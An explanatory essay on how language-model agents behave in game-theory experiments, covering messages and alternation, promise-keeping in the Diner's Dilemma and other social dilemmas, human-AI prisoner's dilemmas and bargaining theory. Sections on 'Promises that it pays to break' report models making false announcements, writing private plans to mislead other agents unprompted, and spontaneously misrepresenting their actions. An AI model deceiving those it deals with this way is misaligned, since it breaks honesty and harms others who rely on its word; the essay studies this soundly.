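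Randomness in how models pick words does not explain the alternation. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had tested the same four models in the prisoner's dilemma in February. In one test they set the temperature to zero, so each model always chose its most probable output. They measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round strayed from a smooth curve. Without messages, the score was 0.524 for Qwen in five of six framings and for Granite in all six. A score of 0.524 is what results when every agent alternates in step. With messages, the score fell to zero in nine of these eleven cases and to 0.10 or less in the other two.

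The February measure can miss changes in individual agents' play because it tracks the population's average. If half the agents alternated out of step with the other half, the average would stay flat and the score would be zero. The switching rate in the later study avoids this problem.

Lorè and colleagues observe that a tendency not to repeat the last output would fit the pattern. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) documents a similar habit in language models that generate coin flips. When people make up a sequence of flips, they alternate about 60% of the time, and models often alternate more. At temperature zero, GPT-4 often alternated strictly between heads and tails. In the silent games, an agent's own past output was almost entirely single letters, so a model may have continued it as it would a made-up sequence of coin flips. Messages would have put sentences between the letters.

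This explanation is a conjecture, because Lorè and colleagues did not vary how the prompt presented earlier rounds. They also always called the actions A and B and listed A first, but a simple preference for one letter would produce steady play, so it can't explain the alternation.

Other results from the February study suggest that the habit is fragile. When Lore and Heydari reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, Qwen's score in the business framing without messages fell from 0.41 to 0.13. One-word messages steadied Qwen and Granite in five of six framings each. But in networks of 50 agents, they made Gemma's play noisier in two of three layouts and Qwen's in one.

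### Where messages made play less steady

All five reversals in the September study came from Gemma or Falcon. When the prompt described two friends, messages increased Falcon's switching in Snowdrift and Harmony, and Gemma's in the stag hunt and Harmony. When the prompt described colleagues, messages increased Gemma's switching in the stag hunt.

Lore and Heydari had already seen something similar in the prisoner's dilemma. At temperature zero, Falcon played smoothly without messages, but messages between friends raised its score from zero to 0.43. They suggested that a friendly setting conflicts with payoffs that reward betrayal, and that messages expose this conflict. The later results fit that idea poorly. None of the five reversals was in the prisoner's dilemma, and in Harmony and the stag hunt a friendly attitude and the payoffs favour the same action. Gemma and Falcon were already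 fairly steady in those two games, so messages could reduce switching only slightly but could increase it more. But that doesn't explain why only the friendly and collegial framings produced reversals.

### Testing the words, the label and the speaker

To test which features of a message mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from 20 games with messages in each combination. They kept the earlier history fixed and changed only the text just before the choice. The irrelevant text was a list of facts such as "The sky is blue" and "Seven is odd". They recorded the model's probability of choosing A in each round and calculated how often choices drawn from those probabilities would switch.

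The table shows how many percentage points each text took off expected switching, compared with no current message. A negative number means more switching.

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
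| Irrelevant facts, not attributed to the partner | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant facts, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The clearest evidence that content matters comes from Qwen. When both were labeled as coming from the partner, a real message reduced Qwen's switching by 21 points more than irrelevant facts did. However, about 8 of those points arose because the irrelevant facts increased switching, as partner replies like "Grass is green" did in every model. Without the partner's label, the same facts reduced switching more than half as much as a real message did in Qwen, and slightly more than a real message did in Falcon.

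Qwen's own sentence steadied its play as much as its partner's did, provided the prompt attributed that sentence to the partner. The effect therefore didn't depend on Qwen receiving what its partner had actually written. But the two agents were copies of one model with a shared history, so their sentences may often have been nearly the same.

Expected switching comes from drift, which is a change in the model's preference between rounds, and from uncertainty within each round. Separating the two helps distinguish the effect of a message's content from the effect of adding any text. If p and q are the probabilities of A in two successive rounds, expected switching equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), where the first term is drift and the other two are uncertainty. A model that moves from 0.9 to 0.1 has little uncertainty in either round, but its expected switching rate is 82%, mostly from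 drift. In Qwen, a real message removed 4.2 points of drift and 8.7 of uncertainty, while unattributed facts removed 1.0 and 6.4. Almost any text reduced Qwen's uncertainty, but a relevant message did more to reduce drift.

Granite is harder to explain. Removing the latest message hardly changed its expected switching, yet allowing messages had cut its switching in actual play by 73.5 points. The replays kept all the earlier messages and the steady play that had followed them, so they could miss an effect that had already built up. Writing a message may also matter, because agents in the silent games had to answer with a single letter and could not put a plan into words. Whole games played with irrelevant text in place of messages would help test this, but Lorè and colleagues used such text only in replays.

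Another set of replays paired each of the partner's possible last actions with each of two standard messages. In the friendly message, the partner said it would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome, and in the selfish one, it said it would put its own highest possible score first. Compared with the friendly message, the selfish message raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points after the partner had chosen A and lowered it by 24.3 points after B. Granite showed the same reversal, with a rise of 19.9 points after A and a fall of 12.7 after B. Falcon's expected switching rose by 39.8 points after A and barely changed after B, while Qwen's effects were under 4 points in either direction.

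The models therefore respond to what a message says and to how it combines with what the partner just did, but this is not the same as reasoning about payoffs. In Harmony, both players choosing A gives the mutually beneficial outcome and each player's own highest score, so the two messages should be interchangeable. Yet all four models treated them differently depending on the partner's last action. In Falcon and Granite, the effect was about as large in Harmony as in the prisoner's dilemma.

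Finally, Lorè and colleagues altered the internal activations of Qwen and Falcon, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. They compared the average activations after the friendly and selfish messages, and treated the difference as a direction that encodes the contrast. They then removed the component along that direction each time an agent chose an action in full prisoner's dilemma games with messages. Removing it at layer 22 of 28 raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%, and removing it at layer 20 raised Falcon's by 58 percentage points. Qwen still made each choice with confidence, so the removal restored its alternation rather than making it indecisive.

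This is good evidence that steady play depends on something in the later layers, but weaker evidence that it depends on the meaning of the messages. The friendly and selfish messages also favour different actions in the prisoner's dilemma, so the direction may partly encode a preference for A over B. The researchers also did not remove a random direction in whole games for comparison.

### Messages made only of numbers

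Some larger models have been tested in whole games with meaningless messages. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They used the same four types of game, with one round or ten, and gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality. Some pairs stayed silent, some wrote in English, and others could send only ten numbers, with no agreed meaning. As a control, a program replaced the agents' messages with random numbers.

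The random numbers carried no information, but they still changed play. In one-round prisoner's dilemmas between two cooperative Mistral agents, cooperation was 59% with random numbers and 95% across the other conditions. In repeated Snowdrift games between a cooperative and a selfish Claude Haiku agent, final-round cooperation was 33% with random numbers and 8% when the agents wrote in English or chose decimal numbers to send. Meaningless text can therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on the model and the game. Buscemi and colleagues measured cooperation, not switching, so these results are not evidence for or against the steadying effect in smaller models.

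When agents chose their own numbers, they usually took them from the payoffs. In one-round Harmony, 65% of the decimal numbers GPT-4o sent were 5, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Such messages were far from random, but they could be useless for predicting what an agent would do. In the stag hunt, the cooperative GPT-4o agent took part in the same exchange of 4s and 3s in 18 games, then cooperated in nine and defected in nine.

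Buscemi and colleagues also tested whether an agent's action depended on the number it had received most often. In one-round games, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 testable combinations when agents sent each other numbers, and in none of 53 when a program supplied random numbers. They argue that only the received message varied between otherwise identical games. But each agent also saw its own message, and the second agent wrote after seeing the first agent's. The first agent might therefore have acted on its own numbers, which the second agent then echoed. The test links agents' choices to the numbers exchanged, but doesn't show that they acted on what the other agent sent.

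A word in the prompt can even keep agents from choosing a dominant action. The Harmony prompt included the statement that "cooperating is always better than not cooperating", yet pairs of Mistral agents prompted to be selfish almost never cooperated in one-round games. In the last round of ten-round games, they cooperated 30% of the time if they could write in English and never otherwise.

### Would larger models behave the same way?

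Messages can also steady play by giving agents information about each other. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in a prisoner's dilemma that reversed 10% of intended actions at random. Messages were useful here because agents could not otherwise tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. Agents wrote each message after choosing an action and could say anything about it. Messages from agents without a deceptive personality carried about half a bit of information about their next action, where one bit would settle a choice between two equally likely options. A neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them.

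Mechanical alternation seems less likely in frontier models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in repeated games without free-form messages. The opponents included programs that always cooperated and programs that always defected, and a model that simply alternated would have cooperated about half the time against either. In cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 instead cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and under 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so it can't have switched often. However, Affonso did not include Harmony, and the frontier models played only one trial against each fixed program.

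If large models don't alternate when they can't send messages, they have no such habit for messages to correct, and the 45-point fall in small models is weak evidence of how a chat channel would affect large ones. Frontier models also put substantial content into their messages. In the conflict game of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), where public messages reduced war overall, GPT-5 sometimes proposed rules for avoiding surprise attacks, but 49% of its messages contained open language of dominance or pre-emption.

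A direct test would have a frontier model play whole games of Harmony either in silence, with real messages, or with irrelevant text, swapping the labels A and B in half of the games. A model that followed its payoffs would choose the better action every time. If the model's choices varied with the text, the cause would not be information about the other player's plans, because the same action is best whatever the other player does.

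## Promises that it pays to break

In Harmony, each player's best action also helps the other. In a social dilemma, each player's best action hurts the others, and when everyone takes it, all end up worse off than if no one had taken it. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case, and the Diner's Dilemma extends it to larger groups. Two recent studies use the Diner's Dilemma to test whether language models keep their promises.

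### Five diners and one bill

Five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive meal costs $8 and gives $10 worth of enjoyment, while a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5 worth. If k of the five order the expensive meal, the bill is 8k + 2(5 − k), and each diner's share is 2 + 1.2k. After subtracting that share from the enjoyment, a diner gains 3 − 1.2k from a cheap meal and 8 − 1.2k from an expensive one.

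A diner who switches from cheap to expensive also raises k by one, and so gains 5 − 1.2 = 3.8, whatever the others order. The switch costs each of the other four 1.2, or 4.8 in total, so the group loses 1. Each diner earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A diner who is alone in ordering the expensive meal earns 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. A diner who is alone in ordering the cheap meal earns −1.8.

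Suppose the diners announce their orders beforehand. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to order the cheap meal is neither self-committing nor self-signalling, and a diner always gains 3.8 by breaking it. For a single dinner, theory therefore predicts that everyone will ignore the promises and earn 2.

Theory does not predict that the diners will lie, though. Because everyone ignores the promises, any rate of promise-breaking from 0 to 100% is possible in equilibrium, and the rate doesn't affect earnings.

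### Why people keep such promises anyway

Talking makes people cooperate far more than this analysis suggests. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) combined experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by about 45 percentage points in one-shot games and about 40 points in repeated ones. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, and by more in larger groups. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face talk and 0.46 for written messages. This difference may help explain why the senders in Charness's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, who wrote on slips of paper, kept so few of their promises.

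Researchers disagree about why people keep promises. In *Promises and Partnership*, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) let one player either choose a guaranteed $5 each or trust a second player. A trusted second player could keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that usually gave the first player $12. So a first player who got nothing could not be sure the second had been selfish. Without messages, 44% of second players chose to roll, compared with 67% when they could write to the first player beforehand.

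Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt. They proposed that people dislike giving others less than they believe those others expect, and that a promise raises expectations. Suppose a diner has promised to order the cheap meal and believes the others expect this with probability q. Breaking the promise leaves the others 4.8 points worse off in total, so their expected disappointment is 4.8q. If each point of disappointment causes the diner guilt worth g points, the diner keeps the promise when 4.8gq is greater than the 3.8 points gained by breaking it.

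Another possibility is that people simply dislike breaking their word. If breaking a promise lowers the diner's utility by c, the diner keeps it when c is greater than 3.8, whatever the others expect. The two explanations are hard to separate because a promise usually both raises expectations and binds the person who made it.

Christoph Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises because they are attached to their own word or because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. Pairs of people exchanged messages before learning which of them would decide how to divide the money. Vanberg then gave some deciders a new partner and let them read that partner's earlier conversation, but did not tell the partner about the switch. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected it to be kept in either case, but only the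 deciders who had not been switched had made that promise themselves. Deciders were more generous when the promise was their own, even though they thought their partners expected about as much in both cases. This favours the first explanation, at least in this game.

### Promises that the experimenter assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in one-shot games with three to five players. Besides the Diner's Dilemma, they used five other games, given here for five players:

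- **El Farol Bar:** Going to the bar pays 10 if at most two agents go, and −5 otherwise. Staying home pays 0.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5. If somebody does, volunteers earn 0 and the rest earn 1.
- **Tragedy of the Commons:** Each agent catches up to five fish, but everyone earns nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- **Public Goods:** Each agent puts up to five tokens in a pool. The pool grows by half, and the agents share it equally.
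- **Weakest Link:** Each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own.

The researchers assigned the models' announcements rather than letting the models choose them. In the prompt, they told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and they worked through the possible combinations. The models' actions differed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

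For comparison, a model that ignored its own announcement would break it 66.7% of the time on average. Each possible announcement appeared equally often, so such a model's action would differ from its announcement half of the time in the three games with two actions and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%. As a group, the nine models kept to their assigned announcements only about ten percentage points more often than a model that ignored them would.

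Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it made itself. Vanberg's results give a reason to doubt this, because people feel less bound by a promise that somebody else made. The models' prompt also included an instruction to maximize their payout but nothing about whether promises mattered. The experiment is better evidence that an announcement in the prompt does little to constrain a model than that a model will break a promise it made itself.

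The researchers also sorted breaches by who would gain if the other players kept their promises. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when doing so could help them without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when it could help them only at the group's expense. But these opportunities arise in different games, so the gap could reflect other differences between the games rather than concern for others. In the Diner's Dilemma, where every profitable breach hurts the group, five of the nine models broke every promise to order the cheap meal.

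Another language model then scored the explanations for 20,428 breaches. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues describe this as unreflective pursuit of payoffs, though they acknowledge that they cannot see reasoning a model doesn't write down. The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, so not mentioning the broken promise is weak evidence that a model was unaware of it.

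In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Samuel Taylor and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had models play variants of two-player games like the prisoner's dilemma and write a free-form message before acting. All the models misrepresented their actions in at least some conditions, generally more often when doing so could benefit them. Models that were better at reasoning also tended to deceive more. Because nobody had told the models to lie, these results are stronger evidence that models will make false promises on their own than cases where models broke announcements assigned to them.

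### Private plans and public announcements

*When Agents Lie*, by the team behind the one-shot study, had five agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. At the start of each round, each agent wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, before all choosing their actions privately. After seeing the results, each agent wrote a short assessment of every other agent and gave it a trust score from 1 to 5. Each agent's assessments and scores went into its own next planning prompt.

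The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in the same six games. In 18 conditions, all five agents used the same model. In another 108, one or two agents used a different model from the rest. Each of the 126 conditions had 20 groups, for about 126,000 decisions in total.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups where every agent ran the same model. The figures in brackets are the share of those breaches in which the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement.

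| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% (none) | 25% (75%) |

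Each model's honesty varies between games, partly as the theory predicts. In Weakest Link, an agent that expects the others to choose 5 does best by choosing 5 too, and an agent that plans to make little effort gains nothing by persuading the others to make more. Honest announcements are therefore in everyone's interest, and GPT and Claude broke fewer announcements there than in any other game. All the Claude agents kept their word in every round and earned the maximum of 5.

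Across the 18 conditions, agents broke 49% of their announcements and had planned about four-fifths of those breaches. The one-shot study's unreflective breaches look very different, but the prompts may explain much of the contrast. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may suggest to a model that the two can differ. Later prompts also showed the agent its own plan, which made the plan easier to follow. The researchers accept that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces a model's choice. Still, the agents wrote plans to mislead without being told to deceive.

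The main exception was GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4% of its breaches were planned. Changing course late makes some sense in this game, because an agent that hears another promise to volunteer no longer needs to do so. But if several agents reason this way, there may be no volunteer left. In the first round, 60% of Claude agents and 98% of Llama agents broke their announcements. Nobody volunteered in any of those 40 groups, so every agent lost 5.

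### Who gained from the broken announcements

GPT and Llama agents broke almost every announcement in the Diner's Dilemma, but in opposite directions. GPT agents promised to order the cheap meal and always ordered the expensive one, so they earned 2.00. Llama agents announced the expensive meal and almost always ordered the cheap one, so they earned 2.99. Each time a Llama agent did this, it lost 3.8 and saved the other four a total of 4.8.

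The trust scores reflected the announcements but not the benefit. Llama agents gave each other an average of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 meant that an agent would definitely defect or lie. GPT's false promises, however, did no harm within its own groups because every agent ordered the expensive meal anyway, so in the terms used for receivers they were ignored rather than manipulative.

Llama's breaches in the El Farol Bar game helped nobody. Its agents almost always announced that they would go to the bar, then stayed home. They earned an average of 0.01, while two agents could have earned 10 each in every round by going.

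### What ten rounds changed

Repetition can make a promise worth keeping. Suppose the five diners order cheap meals until somebody breaks the agreement, and expensive ones from then on. A diner who breaks it gains 3.8 at once and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the diners expect at least 3.8 further rounds on average. If each dinner leads to another with a fixed probability, that probability must be at least about 79%. If everyone knows which dinner is the last, they have no reason to cooperate there, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier dinner, back to the first.

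The prompts in *When Agents Lie* did not say how many rounds there would be. This left room for cooperation in principle, but the agents had no stated reason to expect many more rounds, and they planned each new round from brief assessments of the others instead of a full record.

Claude agents broke all of their promises in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. After the first round they still ordered the expensive meal almost every time, but they mostly said they would. GPT agents kept promising to order the cheap meal and broke at least 90% of their promises in every round. Both models earned 2.00, so Claude's greater honesty did not affect anyone's earnings.

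Public Goods shows why the promise-breaking rate should be reported together with payoffs. An agent gets back only 0.3 for each token it contributes, so a promise to contribute is no more credible than a promise to order the cheap meal. The group's average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can work out from the payoffs how much the agents gave on average.

| Model | Announcements broken, first round | Announcements broken, last round | Average contribution, first round | Average contribution, last round |
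|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

GPT's agents contributed almost nothing, but their announcements became honest. Llama's agents stayed dishonest as their contributions collapsed. Claude's agents became honest and started to contribute, and theirs was the only group that became better off as its announcements became more reliable. That fits the idea that the messages helped them coordinate, but the study had no condition without announcements, so repetition alone could have produced the change.

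Elsewhere, breaches usually became less common. In Weakest Link they fell from 57% to 11% for GPT and from 72% to 10% for Llama. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT's breaches rose from 10% to 33%. The researchers suggest that it learned to leave the volunteering to others, but its average payoff fell from −0.12 to −1.53 over the same rounds.

### One Llama among four Claudes

In *When Agents Lie*, a Llama agent playing the Diner's Dilemma earned 2.99 per round among copies of itself but much less in mixed groups. When it announced first in a group with four Claudes, it earned 0.02 while the Claudes averaged 2.62. With four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 and the others 2.37.

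The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its order to match, while Claude and GPT treat it as cheap talk. Speaking last, after hearing everyone else, did not protect Llama, which supports this explanation. Its earnings fell to −0.10 among the Claudes and to 0.23 among the GPT agents.

We can check this explanation against the payoffs. At the same table, an expensive meal earns 5 more than a cheap one, so the 2.60 gap between Llama and the Claudes means Llama ordered the cheap meal about 52 percentage points more often. The levels of the payoffs imply that the Claudes ordered the expensive meal almost every time and Llama ordered the cheap one in about half of the rounds. Each cheap order lowered Llama's payoff by 3.8, which accounts for the whole difference between the 0.02 it earned and the 2.00 it would have earned by always ordering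 the expensive meal.

But the Claudes broke only 14% of their announcements. Since they almost always ordered the expensive meal, about 86% of their announcements must have been a truthful "expensive". False promises can therefore explain only a minority of Llama's cheap orders. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, so they promised "cheap" far more often than the Claudes did, yet Llama ordered the cheap meal in only about 31% of its rounds with them. If false promises were the main cause, Llama would have ordered it more often with the GPT agents than with the Claudes.

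A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to choose the cheap meal whatever the others announce. In Llama-only groups, it ordered the cheap meal even when almost every agent announced "expensive". The older Llama 3.3 70B also chose the cheap meal in nine of the ten five-player scenarios in the one-shot study. Trust may still have added to this tendency, particularly when Llama spoke last among GPT agents. Replaying the same rounds without the announcements would show how much trust contributed. The mixed groups are good evidence that a cooperative model can lose heavily among uncooperative ones, but weaker evidence that it loses because it trusts their announcements.

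Claude and GPT did not exploit each other. When one GPT agent joined four Claudes, all five ordered the expensive meal and earned about 2.00. About nine in ten announced "cheap" in the first round, but by the fourth they were truthfully announcing "expensive". Trust scores rose, although nobody earned more. When one Claude joined four GPT agents, false promises remained common. The average rates were 44% for Claude and 66% for GPT when Claude announced first.

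An agent can earn more than others without taking advantage of them. In the El Farol Bar game, a Claude that spoke last among four Llamas earned 8.55, while the Llamas earned 0.04. Claude took a place at the bar that the Llamas would have left empty, and they earned about as little without Claude.

### People who could talk to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2, which broke almost every promise to fellow diners, was a reliable partner for people in another experiment. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner or a reset AI. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing.

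With these payoffs, a selfish player can have a reason to keep a promise. If a defection ends cooperation for good, a player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner expects 150 points over an average of five rounds. A player who defects at once expects 105, with 37 from the first round and 17 from each of an average of four more. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the players still need to know what to expect from each other.

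Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to GPT-5.2. The rate rose to 84% with one chat before the first round and 85% with a chat before every round, so the later chats added almost nothing. Balliet likewise found no clear difference between people talking only before a repeated game and talking during it as well.

The chat changed people's opening moves far more than the AI's. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of games in every condition, even without a chat. People opened with cooperation in 50–65% of games without a chat, depending on the game, and in 85–93% when they could chat before each round. The AI's messages were probably informative here, since they gave people a reason to expect cooperation from a partner already inclined to cooperate. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

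Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish a defection only about half the time, even though in any single round keeping a promise to cooperate loses a player points and carrying out a threat by defecting earns them. The people who didn't follow through on threats gave up those points, perhaps because they wanted to restore cooperation.

With a chat before every round, participants and their partners both cooperated in 83% of rounds when the partner was GPT-5.2 and in 69% when it was another person. Anwar and Georgalos estimated the strategies behind these choices. Against the AI, 40% of participants were best described as always cooperating, compared with 15% against a person. The most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. However, the two strategies are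 hard to tell apart, because cooperation was so common that many players who would have retaliated never had a reason to.

The design leaves some doubt about the size of these effects. The participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those who played it silently and those who played another person were in Birmingham. The researchers used the same software and instructions and expected no difference between the sites. Participants also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 with another person, to allow for the AI's slower replies. The rise from 49% to 84% is probably too large for a difference between student groups to explain, but the smaller gap between human and AI partners is less certain.

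Several differences could explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so well here and so badly in the Diner's Dilemma. Here it had one human partner instead of four other agents, a free conversation instead of a single announcement, and a game with a substantial chance of continuing. The two experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

### Reputation, repetition and binding contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of sustaining cooperation that don't depend on trusting a promise. It tested six language models in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two other social dilemmas, and told each agent to maximize its own points. Agents could face the same partners repeatedly, change partners and see a record of their past play, hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or sign a contract that required payments after particular actions.

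In the table, 0% is what agents would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-performing models gradually replaced weaker ones. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain, all models | After better-performing models spread |
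|---|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partners' own games only | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contract | 80% | 100% |

The Diner's Dilemma shows why contracts work. Suppose all five diners sign an agreement that anyone who orders the expensive meal must pay each of the others 1. Switching to that meal still gains a diner 3.8, but the diner now owes the others 4 in total, so the cheap meal is best whatever the others order. Everyone earns 3, and nobody owes a penalty. If the agreement were only a promise, a diner who had ordered the expensive meal would have no reason to pay the penalty.

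Reputation did much worse, although theory allows full cooperation with it too. Part of the reason was that agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Adding information about a partner's earlier partners made the results slightly worse. An agent that keeps its promises gains little from its reputation if the agents it meets next don't respond to it.

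Repetition improved most in the simulation, from 59% to 99%, without any enforcement. Some weaker models had defected even when cooperation would have benefited them more over time, and the simulation reduced their share of the population. This suggests that capable agents that expect to meet again may need less enforcement than the 59% average implies.

Contracts also have drawbacks. With contracts in the mixed population, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 56% of the gain from full cooperation, while Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning got 114%, more than an equal split would give it. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games. A contract also needs an enforcer, and agents from different companies may have no common authority that can move money between them.

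The agents had to communicate to use these tools, since they proposed contracts and voted on them. But *CoopEval* has no talk-only condition, so we cannot tell how much of the gain from contracts comes from enforcement and how much from agreeing on a shared plan. An experiment in which agents propose and vote on the same contracts, but payments are voluntary, would separate the two.

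## A buyer and a seller haggling over a price

The five diners all know what each meal costs and how much the others would enjoy it. Someone buying a used bicycle usually doesn't know the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller doesn't know the most the buyer would pay. Each has a reason to hide their own limit, and hiding it can prevent a sale that both wanted.

### Why good deals fail

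Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how much a buyer and seller can lose through such secrecy in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Suppose the bicycle is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller. Each value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and each person knows only their own. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise the seller keeps the bicycle. Economists call this a double auction.

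A lower bid reduces the price the buyer pays but also the chance of a sale. Suppose the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so that asks are equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer who bids b within that range trades with probability (3/2)(b − 1/4) and then pays 3b/4 + 1/16 on average. The buyer's expected gain is

(3/2)(b − 1/4)(v − 3b/4 − 1/16),

which is largest at b = 2v/3 + 1/12. If buyers bid this way, the same calculation for the seller gives the asking rule we started with, so the two rules form an equilibrium.

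The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.75 bids about 0.58, and a seller with a cost of 0.60 asks for 0.65. They don't trade, although any price between 0.60 and 0.75 would have left both better off.

If every pair with v above c traded, the average gain would be 1/6, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero. In this equilibrium it is 9/64, or about 84% of what is possible. Trade would benefit 50% of pairs, but only 28% trade, and the lost deals are the ones with the smallest gains.

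Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no redesign of the trading rules can remove this loss. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (2025) defines full efficiency as trade happening whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that the two values are independent and drawn from overlapping ranges. They showed that no trading rule can then be fully efficient if both sides must have a reason to report truthfully, neither may expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

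One way to make honesty safe is to have the buyer pay c and the seller receive v, so that neither side's price depends on what that side reports. Both will then be honest, but somebody must cover the difference between v and c, which averages 1/6, the entire gain from the trade. In larger markets, the loss can be small. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a rule that keeps traders honest without a subsidy by cancelling at most one trade, between the buyer and seller with the least to gain. With only one buyer and one seller, the cancelled trade may be the only one.

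Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that 9/64 is the most any unsubsidised rule can achieve in the example with values from 0 to 1. The limit still holds if the two sides talk first, because any equilibrium of talking and then bidding amounts to a trading rule of the kind they studied.

### Bluffs and claims of keenness

A buyer haggling over a bicycle says, "I can't go above 0.50." If the seller believed this and lowered the price, every buyer with a higher limit would say it too, so the seller should ignore it. For the same reason, the seller should ignore a claim that another shop has offered the same bicycle for less, unless the buyer can show a written quote.

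Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (1989) that a vaguer statement, such as "I'm not very interested", can be credible. A buyer or seller who says this may get a better price, but the other side may also stop negotiating. People with a lot to gain from a deal are less willing to take that risk.

Here is a simple example of how this works. Before bidding, the buyer and seller each say whether they are keen. Both expect their words to lead to the following prices, which each can still refuse:

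| | Seller: keen | Seller: not keen |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer: keen** | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **Buyer: not keen** | 0.40 | talks end |

Suppose sellers with costs up to 0.30 say they are keen. A buyer with a value of 0.90 who admits to being keen has a 30% chance of meeting a keen seller and gaining 0.40, and a 30% chance of meeting a seller who isn't keen but will accept 0.60, which gives the buyer 0.30. The buyer's average gain is 0.21. A buyer who feigned indifference would gain 0.50 with a keen seller and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 0.15.

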